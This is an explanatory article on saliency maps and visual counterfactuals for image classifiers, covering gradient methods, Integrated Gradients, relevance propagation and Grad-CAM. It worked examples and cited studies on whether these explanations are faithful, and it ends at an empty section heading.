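# Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations for image classifiers, and how faithful they are

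## What saliency maps and counterfactuals claim, and what makes them faithful

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "horse", "garbage truck" or "malignant lesion". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. A person can learn very little from reading those numbers about why the network classified a particular photograph as a horse, so researchers have built methods that explain single decisions. Two of the main families are saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that the classifier relied on, and visual counterfactuals, which show what would have to change in the image for the classifier to decide differently. An explanation is faithful if it is right about the network, and either kind can look convincing without being faithful.

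### Scores, feature maps and tokens

A classifier produces one number for each category, and the category with the highest number wins. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a typical example. They trained their network on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and gave it 1,000 outputs, one per class. The raw outputs of such a network are its logits. Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

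$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all the classes.

"Classifier score" can mean either a logit or a probability, but a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose a network with two classes gives "dog" and "cat" a logit of 2 each, so each has a probability of 50%. An edit to the image that lowers the cat logit to 0 raises the probability of "dog" to 88%, even though the dog logit is still 2. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used logits when they generated images to maximise a class score. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prefer probabilities for testing explanations, because probabilities are bounded and closer to what the model actually outputs. The target class is the class whose score a method explains, whether that score is a logit or a probability.

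In a convolutional network, each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger patterns such as an eye or a wheel. The grids usually shrink through the network, and the final layers turn them into class scores. Many explanation methods use the last convolutional layer, where, according to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), researchers expect the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial position. But the grids there are coarse. In the network described in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a late stage has a grid of 14 × 14 cells, each standing for a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. A map built on that grid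 can show which part of the hand mattered, but not the edges of single fingers.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token, and adds a classification token, from which the class scores usually come. In every layer, the tokens exchange information through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each token takes from every other. Plotting how much the classification token takes from each patch gives a simple saliency map. However, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, warn that raw attention shows only part of how information flows through the network and does not necessarily match importance.

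### Two kinds of claim

A saliency map is an array of numbers that rate how important each pixel or region of an image is to the target class score. Simonyan and colleagues describe the aim as ranking an image's pixels by their influence on the score of one class. People usually view the result as a heatmap over the photograph. The map amounts to a claim that certain regions of the image supported the score and the others did not.

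That claim is ambiguous because "influence" can mean several things. It might mean how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, how far the score falls when a region is removed, or how much of the total score to credit to a region. What counts as influence also depends on the user's question. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih tzu?". A map that marks fur texture may answer the second question well but be irrelevant to why the network classified the animal as a dog rather than a cat.

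*FiRe* (2026) defines a visual counterfactual as an alternative image that changes the classifier's prediction while preserving everything irrelevant to the decision. Some methods generate this image from scratch. Others, as *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) describes, take a "distractor" photograph from the other class and look for the smallest region to swap in. Counterfactuals are useful when the classifier has made a mistake. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a brain scan that contains a tumour but that the model classes as "no tumour". The counterfactual is approximately the smallest change to the fewest pixels that would have produced "tumour", which gives a clinician some idea of what the model missed.

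Small changes that flip a classifier's decision are easy to find. An adversarial example does this with a faint disturbance that often looks like random noise and reveals nothing to a person about what the classifier has learned. So *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) requires the change to be meaningful as well as minimal. Ideally, each counterfactual alters a single concept, and a set of them for the same image covers all the features the classifier uses.

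### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be right about the model and look wrong to people. The standard example comes from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small local features across the whole image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

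The network's saliency maps highlighted the horse, while those for the Fisher vector classifier put almost all the weight on the bottom left corner, where the photograph carried a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported such tags on about a fifth of the horse images in a benchmark that researchers had used for years without noticing them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from the horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse.

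For the Fisher vector classifier, then, a faithful map of a tagged photograph marks the tag. A map that marks the horse is plausible for both classifiers but faithful only for the deep network. Both classifiers give the same answer for the same photograph, so nobody can tell from the photograph and the map alone whether the map is faithful. Editing the image and running the classifiers again showed which map was faithful to each.

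Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, and on some of them the Fisher vector classifier relied on wooden hurdles and other features of horse shows. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the deep network's maps into clusters, they found that it also used a shortcut. For some aeroplane pictures, it relied on the plain blue borders that preprocessing had added to make the images square.

Newer models do the same. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined CLIP, a widely used network that learned from images paired with text. CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of garbage truck photographs. A classifier built on CLIP told eight kinds of truck apart with 85.0% accuracy, and pasting the logo onto every image cut that to 80.5%. A medical version of CLIP treated chest X-rays of COVID patients as similar because of text printed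 on the scans. A COVID detector built on it was 88.6% accurate overall, but it raised a false alarm on 40% of the COVID-negative scans from one of its two data sources.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need one. They rule out human annotations for a similar reason. Their paper is about language processing, but the same distinction applies to images. Checking whether a saliency map falls inside a box that somebody drew around the horse measures plausibility, and a map that correctly showed the classifier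 relying on the copyright tag would fail that check.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model works.

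An experiment in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) shows that the two properties can differ widely. The researchers pasted small pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and added a cue that went with the correct class, such as a coloured square in the corner. They trained some networks with an extra penalty that pushed the saliency map onto the garment. This raised the share of the map on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the cue had become random by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the garment raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The uncorrected networks' maps could score very well on faithfulness because they marked the coloured square.

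Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the network it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think that searching for one more counterexample is unproductive and that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. For Poolpol and colleagues, an ideal saliency map marks every region that substantially influences the output and no other region.

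A faithful explanation can still mislead a reader who reads too much into it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked at text systems that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, so the highlighted words are faithful by construction. Yet the pattern of highlighting, without the words, predicted the decision better than chance, at 62.8% against 50% in one case. The position of the highlights may have carried part of the answer, which no ordinary reader would suspect. Saliency maps can be misread in a similar way. A bright spot on a horse's head shows only a location, and it could come from the texture of the mane as easily as from the shape of the head.

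A counterfactual can be partly checked by running the altered image through the classifier to see whether the decision changes. But adversarial examples also pass this check, and a realistic image may include changes that had nothing to do with the decision. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that existing methods focus too narrowly on image quality and small changes, and neglect whether the explanation is faithful, understandable and sufficient.

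Researchers test the faithfulness of both kinds of explanation in three main ways. They can mask the regions that the explanation marks as important and measure how far the target class score falls. They can alter the model, such as by replacing its trained weights with random ones, and check whether the explanation changes too. They can also add a feature known to determine the class, such as a coloured square, and check whether the explanation marks it.

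### A toy classifier

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows why "importance" is hard to pin down even with full knowledge of the model. Its pictures have three patches: wing a, wing b and beak c. Each letter is 1 when the patch is visible and 0 when the patch is black. The score is

$$s = 3\min(1, a+b) + c$$

and the answer is "bird" when s is above 2. The wing term reaches its maximum as soon as one wing is visible, so a second wing adds nothing.

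| Visible patches | Score s | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both wings and beak | 4 | bird |
| One wing and beak | 4 | bird |
| Both wings | 3 | bird |
| One wing | 3 | bird |
| Beak | 1 | not bird |
| None | 0 | not bird |

The full picture scores 4. Blackening one wing changes nothing. Blackening the beak lowers the score to 3 but doesn't change the answer. Blackening both wings lowers the score to 1 and changes the answer.

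An ordinary network can compute the wing term with a single unit, because min(1, a+b) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), and the most common type of artificial neuron takes the maximum of zero and some sum. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same construction to show that methods which perturb one input at a time can underestimate a feature, because when both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The toy does simplify by defining black as "absent", whereas a black square in a real photograph is one more thing for the network to process.

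Methods for explaining classifiers do not all rank the three patches by importance in the same way. The beak is the only patch whose removal alone lowers the score. But the wings together account for three of the four points, and the classifier still labels a picture "bird" if it has only one wing, and not if it has only the beak.

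## Gradients, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation

Many saliency methods start from the target class score and work backwards through the network until every pixel has a number. This takes little compute because it uses backpropagation, the same calculation used to adjust a network's weights during training. But the methods give different results even for the toy bird classifier, where some attribute none of the score to the wings and others attribute three quarters of it.

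### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of each weight then shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

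The vector w is the gradient of the class score. It has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes as that channel's value changes. A single backward pass computes all the entries. To get one number per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values and kept the largest of the three channels.

The bright pixels in a gradient map are the ones where a small change would move the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object, and tested this by building an object locator. They took the top 5% of pixels as a seed, extended it to neighbouring areas of similar colour and drew a box around the result. Although their network was trained without bounding boxes, the locator had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner. This shows that the gradient carries information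 about where objects are, but not whether it marks what the classifier relied on.

The toy classifier's gradient on the full picture is (0, 0, 1) for wing a, wing b and beak. Either wing alone would keep the wing term at its maximum, so brightening or dimming one slightly has no effect. This is called saturation, where a feature contributes a lot to the score but small changes to it don't change the score.

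Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient value by the pixel value. In a linear model, the product is exactly what that pixel adds to the score. In the toy example, the multiplication changes nothing because all three patches have the value 1, and the credits add up to 1 although the score is 4. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two side effects of the multiplication. A sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map even if the gradient has none there. And if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Many networks take pixel values with the average subtracted, so their maps can't highlight pixels of the average colour.

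Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass. Most units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), the max(0, …) units from the toy classifier. An ordinary backward pass stops at every ReLU whose output is zero for this image. Guided backpropagation also discards the signal wherever it is negative, so it keeps only chains of positive influence. The maps are very sharp, but Smilkov and colleagues found that they often failed on images with plain backgrounds and were the weakest of the methods they compared at separating two objects in one picture. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues saw no change in the maps when they replaced trained weights with random ones, which is evidence against the maps' faithfulness.

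### Averaging over noisy copies

Plain gradient maps tend to look like static with a rough outline of the object in it. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient jumps about over distances too small to see. They took one photograph and moved it gradually towards a copy with a tiny amount of random noise. The two looked identical to a person and the network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average the gradient map $M_c$ over n noisy copies of the image:

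$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Judging by eye, they got the best-looking maps with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The evidence that averaging makes maps steadier is better. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured how much a map can change when the image changes slightly. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the figure was 0.770 for the plain gradient and 0.242 for SmoothGrad.

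*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that, with enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred classifier, whose score for each image is the original classifier's average score over noisy versions of that image. SmoothGrad is therefore faithful to the network's average behaviour near the photograph. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs until after averaging. If their absolute values are averaged instead, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

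VarGrad takes the variance of the same noisy gradients instead of their mean:

$$V_c(x) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[M_c(x+\varepsilon_k)\big]$$

SmoothGrad and VarGrad give different results on the toy example. In the picture with one wing and the beak, a + b is exactly 1, which puts the wing term at its corner. In about half of the noisy copies, a + b falls below 1 and both wing gradients are 3. In the rest, they are 0. SmoothGrad therefore gives about 1.5 to each wing, including the black one, and 1 to the beak. VarGrad gives 2.25 to each wing and 0 to the beak. High VarGrad values mark features whose influence is unstable near this image, so a feature with constant influence gets 0.

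The noise SmoothGrad adds to an image can also push black pixels below the minimum value a real image can contain. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples, and puts their share at up to 12.62%.

### Integrated Gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) try to fix saturation. Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which has the same shape as the toy's wing term but only one input. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x must be responsible for the output being 1 rather than 0. They therefore require a property they call sensitivity, which means that if an image and a reference image differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must receive some credit.

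Integrated Gradients meets the requirement by fading the photograph in from the reference image and adding up the gradients along the way. Let x be the photograph, x′ the reference image (often black) and F the class score. At a fraction α of the way, the picture is x′ + α(x − x′), and its score is

$$g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)$$

By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

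Each term of the sum belongs to one pixel. Integrating a pixel's term from α = 0 to α = 1 gives its credit:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), so the credits of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property, called completeness, means that a credit of 1.5 is 1.5 points of the class score. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral. They advise checking the approximation by adding up the credits, and using more steps if the total is too far from F(x) − F(x′).

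For the full toy picture and a black reference, all three patches brighten together as α goes from 0 to 1. The wing term is 3 min(1, 2α). Its gradient for each wing is 3 up to α = 1/2 and 0 after that, so each wing gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The beak's gradient is always 1, so it gets 1. The attributions (1.5, 1.5, 1) add up to 4, the full score.

The gradient (0, 0, 1) and the Integrated Gradients result (1.5, 1.5, 1) are both correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how a slight change to the finished picture would affect the score, and a slight change to a wing has no effect. Integrated Gradients measures how each part contributed as the picture appeared and the score rose from 0 to 4, and the wings contributed three of those points. Blackening one wing wouldn't change the score, even though Integrated Gradients credits each wing with 1.5 points. Neither map shows that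 a single wing is enough for "bird".

Integrated Gradients is one of many ways to divide up the same total. If wing a fades in completely before wing b, wing a gets all three points and the credits are (3, 0, 1). In the opposite order they are (0, 3, 1). Every path satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features that play identical roles and have equal values. This argument is weaker if averaging over several paths is allowed. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a black reference and the input (1, 3), the straight line gives all the credit to x₁. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs could appear (the Shapley method from game theory) gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

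Integrated Gradients has found at least one real fault. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and several atoms in the same molecule got identical credit although they had different neighbours. The network could not tell those atoms apart because its architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about bonds.

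### The reference image

Each pixel's credit contains the factor (x_i − x′_i). With a black reference, x_i = x′_i for every pixel of the black ball, so the ball again gets exactly zero credit, however the network uses it. A white reference would allow the ball to get credit but would give the white background none.

The choice of reference image also changes what the map explains. If the reference for the toy is a picture with one wing and nothing else, the wing term is already at its maximum at the start and the credits are (0, 0, 1). They account for the rise from 3 to 4, which is due to the beak alone. Integrated Gradients can therefore give either the gradient's result or the result from a black reference, depending on the reference image.

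Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference image that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score is not enough, because an adversarial example can also have one, and traces of it would show up in the map. Black and random noise both qualify, and they found that black gives cleaner edges. Sarpong and Commey describe other options. The average of all ImageNet photographs is a uniform grey, so using it means that grey pixels, rather than black ones, get no attribution. A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to a natural image. Expected Gradients averages the results over random training images used as references, so no single colour always gets zero attribution. Other methods use a reference from a different class, which makes the map a kind of counterfactual.

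A second problem with fading in from black is that the half-faded pictures are unlike anything in the training data, so the network's gradients there may mean little. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, try to solve both problems by learning the path. They prove that, under a set of axioms, the path determines how credit is shared out along it, so only the path has to be chosen. To choose it, they use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least effort. They train a generative model called Rectified Flow to turn random noise into realistic images along paths that are as short and direct as possible. To explain a photograph, they run the model backwards to find the noise image it would have come from, then forwards again, adding up the classifier's gradients at each step. The reference image is therefore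 different for each photograph, and because it is noise, a black pixel will almost never match its reference value.

The learned paths bring modest gains. One test replaces pixels with zeros, starting with the highest-rated, and tracks the class score, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the learned paths scored 0.456 and ordinary Integrated Gradients 0.670. On a set of celebrity faces, the scores were 0.184 and 0.188. Paths from a standard diffusion model did slightly better still (0.444 and 0.175), and the spread between images was larger than any of these differences. A second round of training on the flow's own output made the maps more reproducible, and the similarity between maps from models with different random seeds rose from 0.716 to 0.911.

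Most of the method's benefit probably comes from the reference image rather than the curve of the path. In the theory's ideal case, each path is a straight line, and the method reduces to Integrated Gradients with a well-chosen noise image as the reference. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary Integrated Gradients between the same two endpoints, it performed about as well as the learned path.

### Relevance propagation

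Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as an amount to share out. The output unit of the target class starts with relevance equal to its score. That relevance then moves down one layer at a time, and each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If $x_i$ is the output of unit i and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and the basic rule is

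$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

For any unit j, the fractions on the right add up to 1, so all of its relevance passes to the layer below. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, down to the pixels, which is called the conservation principle. This resembles completeness, but the formula has no reference image.

In practice, relevance propagation still has an implicit reference of zero. A black pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing to any unit, so it gets no relevance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that in ReLU networks the basic propagation rule is roughly equivalent to Input×Gradient and shares that method's hidden zero reference. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two match in networks without biases, the constants that most units add to their inputs. In networks with biases, the match depends on whether the biases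 also receive relevance.

The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is close to zero. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, but this loses some relevance. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that add to 1. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes as a drawback that users have to adjust these settings, or mix several rules, for each dataset. Mixing rules is normal. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule for the classification layer and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers. Networks with attention need additional rules.

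A more basic objection comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. Two networks can give the same output for every possible image and still differ inside. They argue that such networks should get identical explanations, a requirement they call implementation invariance, and they show a pair for which relevance propagation gives different ones. The toy classifier provides such a pair as well. One network computes the wing term with a single ReLU, as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). The other uses two, as max(0, a + b) − max(0, a + b − 1). For the full picture, with the basic rule and no share for the biases, the credits for wing a, wing b and beak are:

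| Method | Network with one ReLU | Network with two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients from black | (1.5, 1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1.5, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0, 1) | (3, 3, 1) |
| Relevance propagation | (0, 0, 4) | (1.5, 1.5, 1) |

In the first network, the ReLU outputs zero for the full picture, so the beak is assigned the entire score. In the second network, the two ReLUs contribute 6 and −3 to the score. Each wing gets 3 from one and −1.5 from the other, for a total of 1.5. Relevance is conserved exactly in both networks.

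The difference might be reasonable if an explanation is meant to reflect how a network works, since the two networks compute the score in different ways. But a credit of 4 for the beak is hard to defend under any interpretation, because the beak never adds more than one point to the score in either network. Conservation allows such a credit because it fixes only the sum of the credits, not how they are divided among the inputs.

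### Why gradient maps look noisy

Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the noise in saliency maps reflects the network's real dependence on pixels scattered across the image. Later work suggests that the noise also depends on how the backward pass is computed and how the network was trained.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, attribute the instability of gradient maps to hard switches in the network. A ReLU either passes the backward signal or blocks it. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, sends the whole signal back to that value's position. A tiny change in the image can flip some of these switches and make whole pieces of the map appear or vanish. They left the classifier unchanged and softened the switches only in the backward pass, so that a ReLU whose input is just below zero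 still passes part of the signal.

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the change on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two convolutional networks, using four explanation methods and five measures of quality. Results clearly improved in 33 of the 40 comparisons. For the plain gradient on ResNet-50, the map's sensitivity to small changes in the image fell from 0.952 to 0.119. Infidelity, the error in using the map to predict how the score responds to a change in the image, fell from 83.3 to 6.0. The classifier's outputs stayed identical, so much of the instability must come from taking a derivative at a single point. The softened map is no longer the true gradient, but they justify it as an estimate of the average gradient nearby, which assumes that the inputs to different units vary independently.

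Training matters too. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work out why for a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth curve. When the image changes from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

$$\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

Maps are therefore stable when the score function has little curvature and the weights are small. Adversarial training should make them more stable. At each step it looks for the small change to the image that most increases the network's loss, and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly.

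Bhusal and colleagues trained three versions of a network on each of three datasets: one normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an added smoothing block. The block sits after the first convolutional stage. It blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result back to the originals. The datasets were small pictures of clothing (FMNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a selection of ten easy ImageNet classes. They compared the maps on 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. These are the results for plain gradient maps:

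| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Output instability | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, normal | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| FMNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| FMNIST, adversarial + smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
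| CIFAR-10, adversarial + smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, normal | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial + smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Sparsity is higher when the map concentrates on fewer pixels. Output instability is higher when the map changes a lot while the logits barely change. ROAD tests faithfulness by masking the highest-rated pixels first, and a higher score is better.

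On FMNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the maps much sparser, so much of the clutter in ordinary gradient maps comes from the model. Adding noise to the image also changed the maps less, and smoothing reduced the change further. Adversarial training increased output instability on all three datasets. Smoothing partly reduced it, though hardly at all on CIFAR-10, and never to the level of normal training.

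On FMNIST, the noisy maps of the normal network had a ROAD score of 0.22, and the clean maps of the adversarially trained network scored 0.21. A noisy map can evidently be about as faithful to its own network as a clean map is to another. Smoothing raised the ROAD score on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19, but it slightly lowered the scores for Integrated Gradients on both ImageNette (0.40 to 0.38) and FMNIST (0.31 to 0.28).

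People preferred the cleaner maps in a study by Bhusal and colleagues, who showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. The students rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Trust ratings were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. In a side-by-side choice, 58% picked the smoothed version as the easiest to understand. These results measure plausibility, and some students praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better. The cleaner maps also explain different, less accurate networks, with accuracy on ImageNette falling from 96.3% to 66.6%, so they don't show why the original network made its decisions.

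## Grad-CAM and other class activation maps

Class activation maps assign importance to positions in a network's last convolutional layer instead of to pixels in the image. The signal from the class score passes back through only the final few layers, so the maps have little of the noise that makes pixel gradients hard to read. But their resolution is limited to that layer's coarse grid, and the best-known method, Grad-CAM, sometimes highlights places that had no effect on the score.

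### From feature maps to a heatmap

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with one particular kind of ending. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and a single layer of weights then turns the averages into class scores. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in the grid and $w_k^c$ the weight of map k for class c, the score is

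$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Both expressions contain the same terms in a different order. The bracket on the right gives one number for each grid cell, and these numbers form the class activation map. Their average is the class score, so the map divides the score exactly among the cells.

Suppose a network ends in two feature maps, each with four cells:

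$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps average 2. If their weights for "dog" are 2 and −1, the dog score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2. The class activation map is

$$2A^1 - A^2=\begin{pmatrix}8&-4\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left cell gives most of the support for "dog", and the top right cell counts against it. The last step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and lay it on top.

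Many networks don't end this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to cut the final layers off existing networks, add average pooling and retrain them on ImageNet. The share of images misclassified on the first guess rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. The maps also explain the altered network rather than the original.

### Grad-CAM

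Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by taking the weights from gradients. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Backpropagate from the target class's logit to those feature maps, and stop there.
3. Average the gradient over all the cells of each feature map. The average is that map's weight.
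4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative results to zero with a ReLU.
5. Scale the result so that its maximum is 1, and enlarge it to the size of the image.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In the dog example, each cell supplies a quarter of its map's average, so the gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 everywhere in the first map and −0.25 everywhere in the second. The weighted sum and the final map are

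$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the CAM result divided by four, with the negative cell removed and the rest rescaled. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in this way for every network that ends in average pooling and one layer of weights. Grad-CAM also works on networks with several final layers and for other tasks, such as captioning.

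Removing the ReLU raised the error in locating ImageNet objects from 59.65% to 74.98%, because negative cells often belong to other objects in the picture.

Less obviously, step 5 scales every map with any positive cell to a maximum of 1, so a bright spot shows where the support for a class is concentrated but not how much support there is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network classified it as an airliner with over 99.99% probability. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness, but the scaled map would have a bright spot however small its positive values were before scaling.

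Researchers have used these maps to find shortcuts that classifiers learned. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

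The Grad-CAM paper provides limited direct evidence that the maps are faithful. Researchers covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how the class score changed, and compared the changes with each method's map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is weak agreement, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

### Why the maps are coarse

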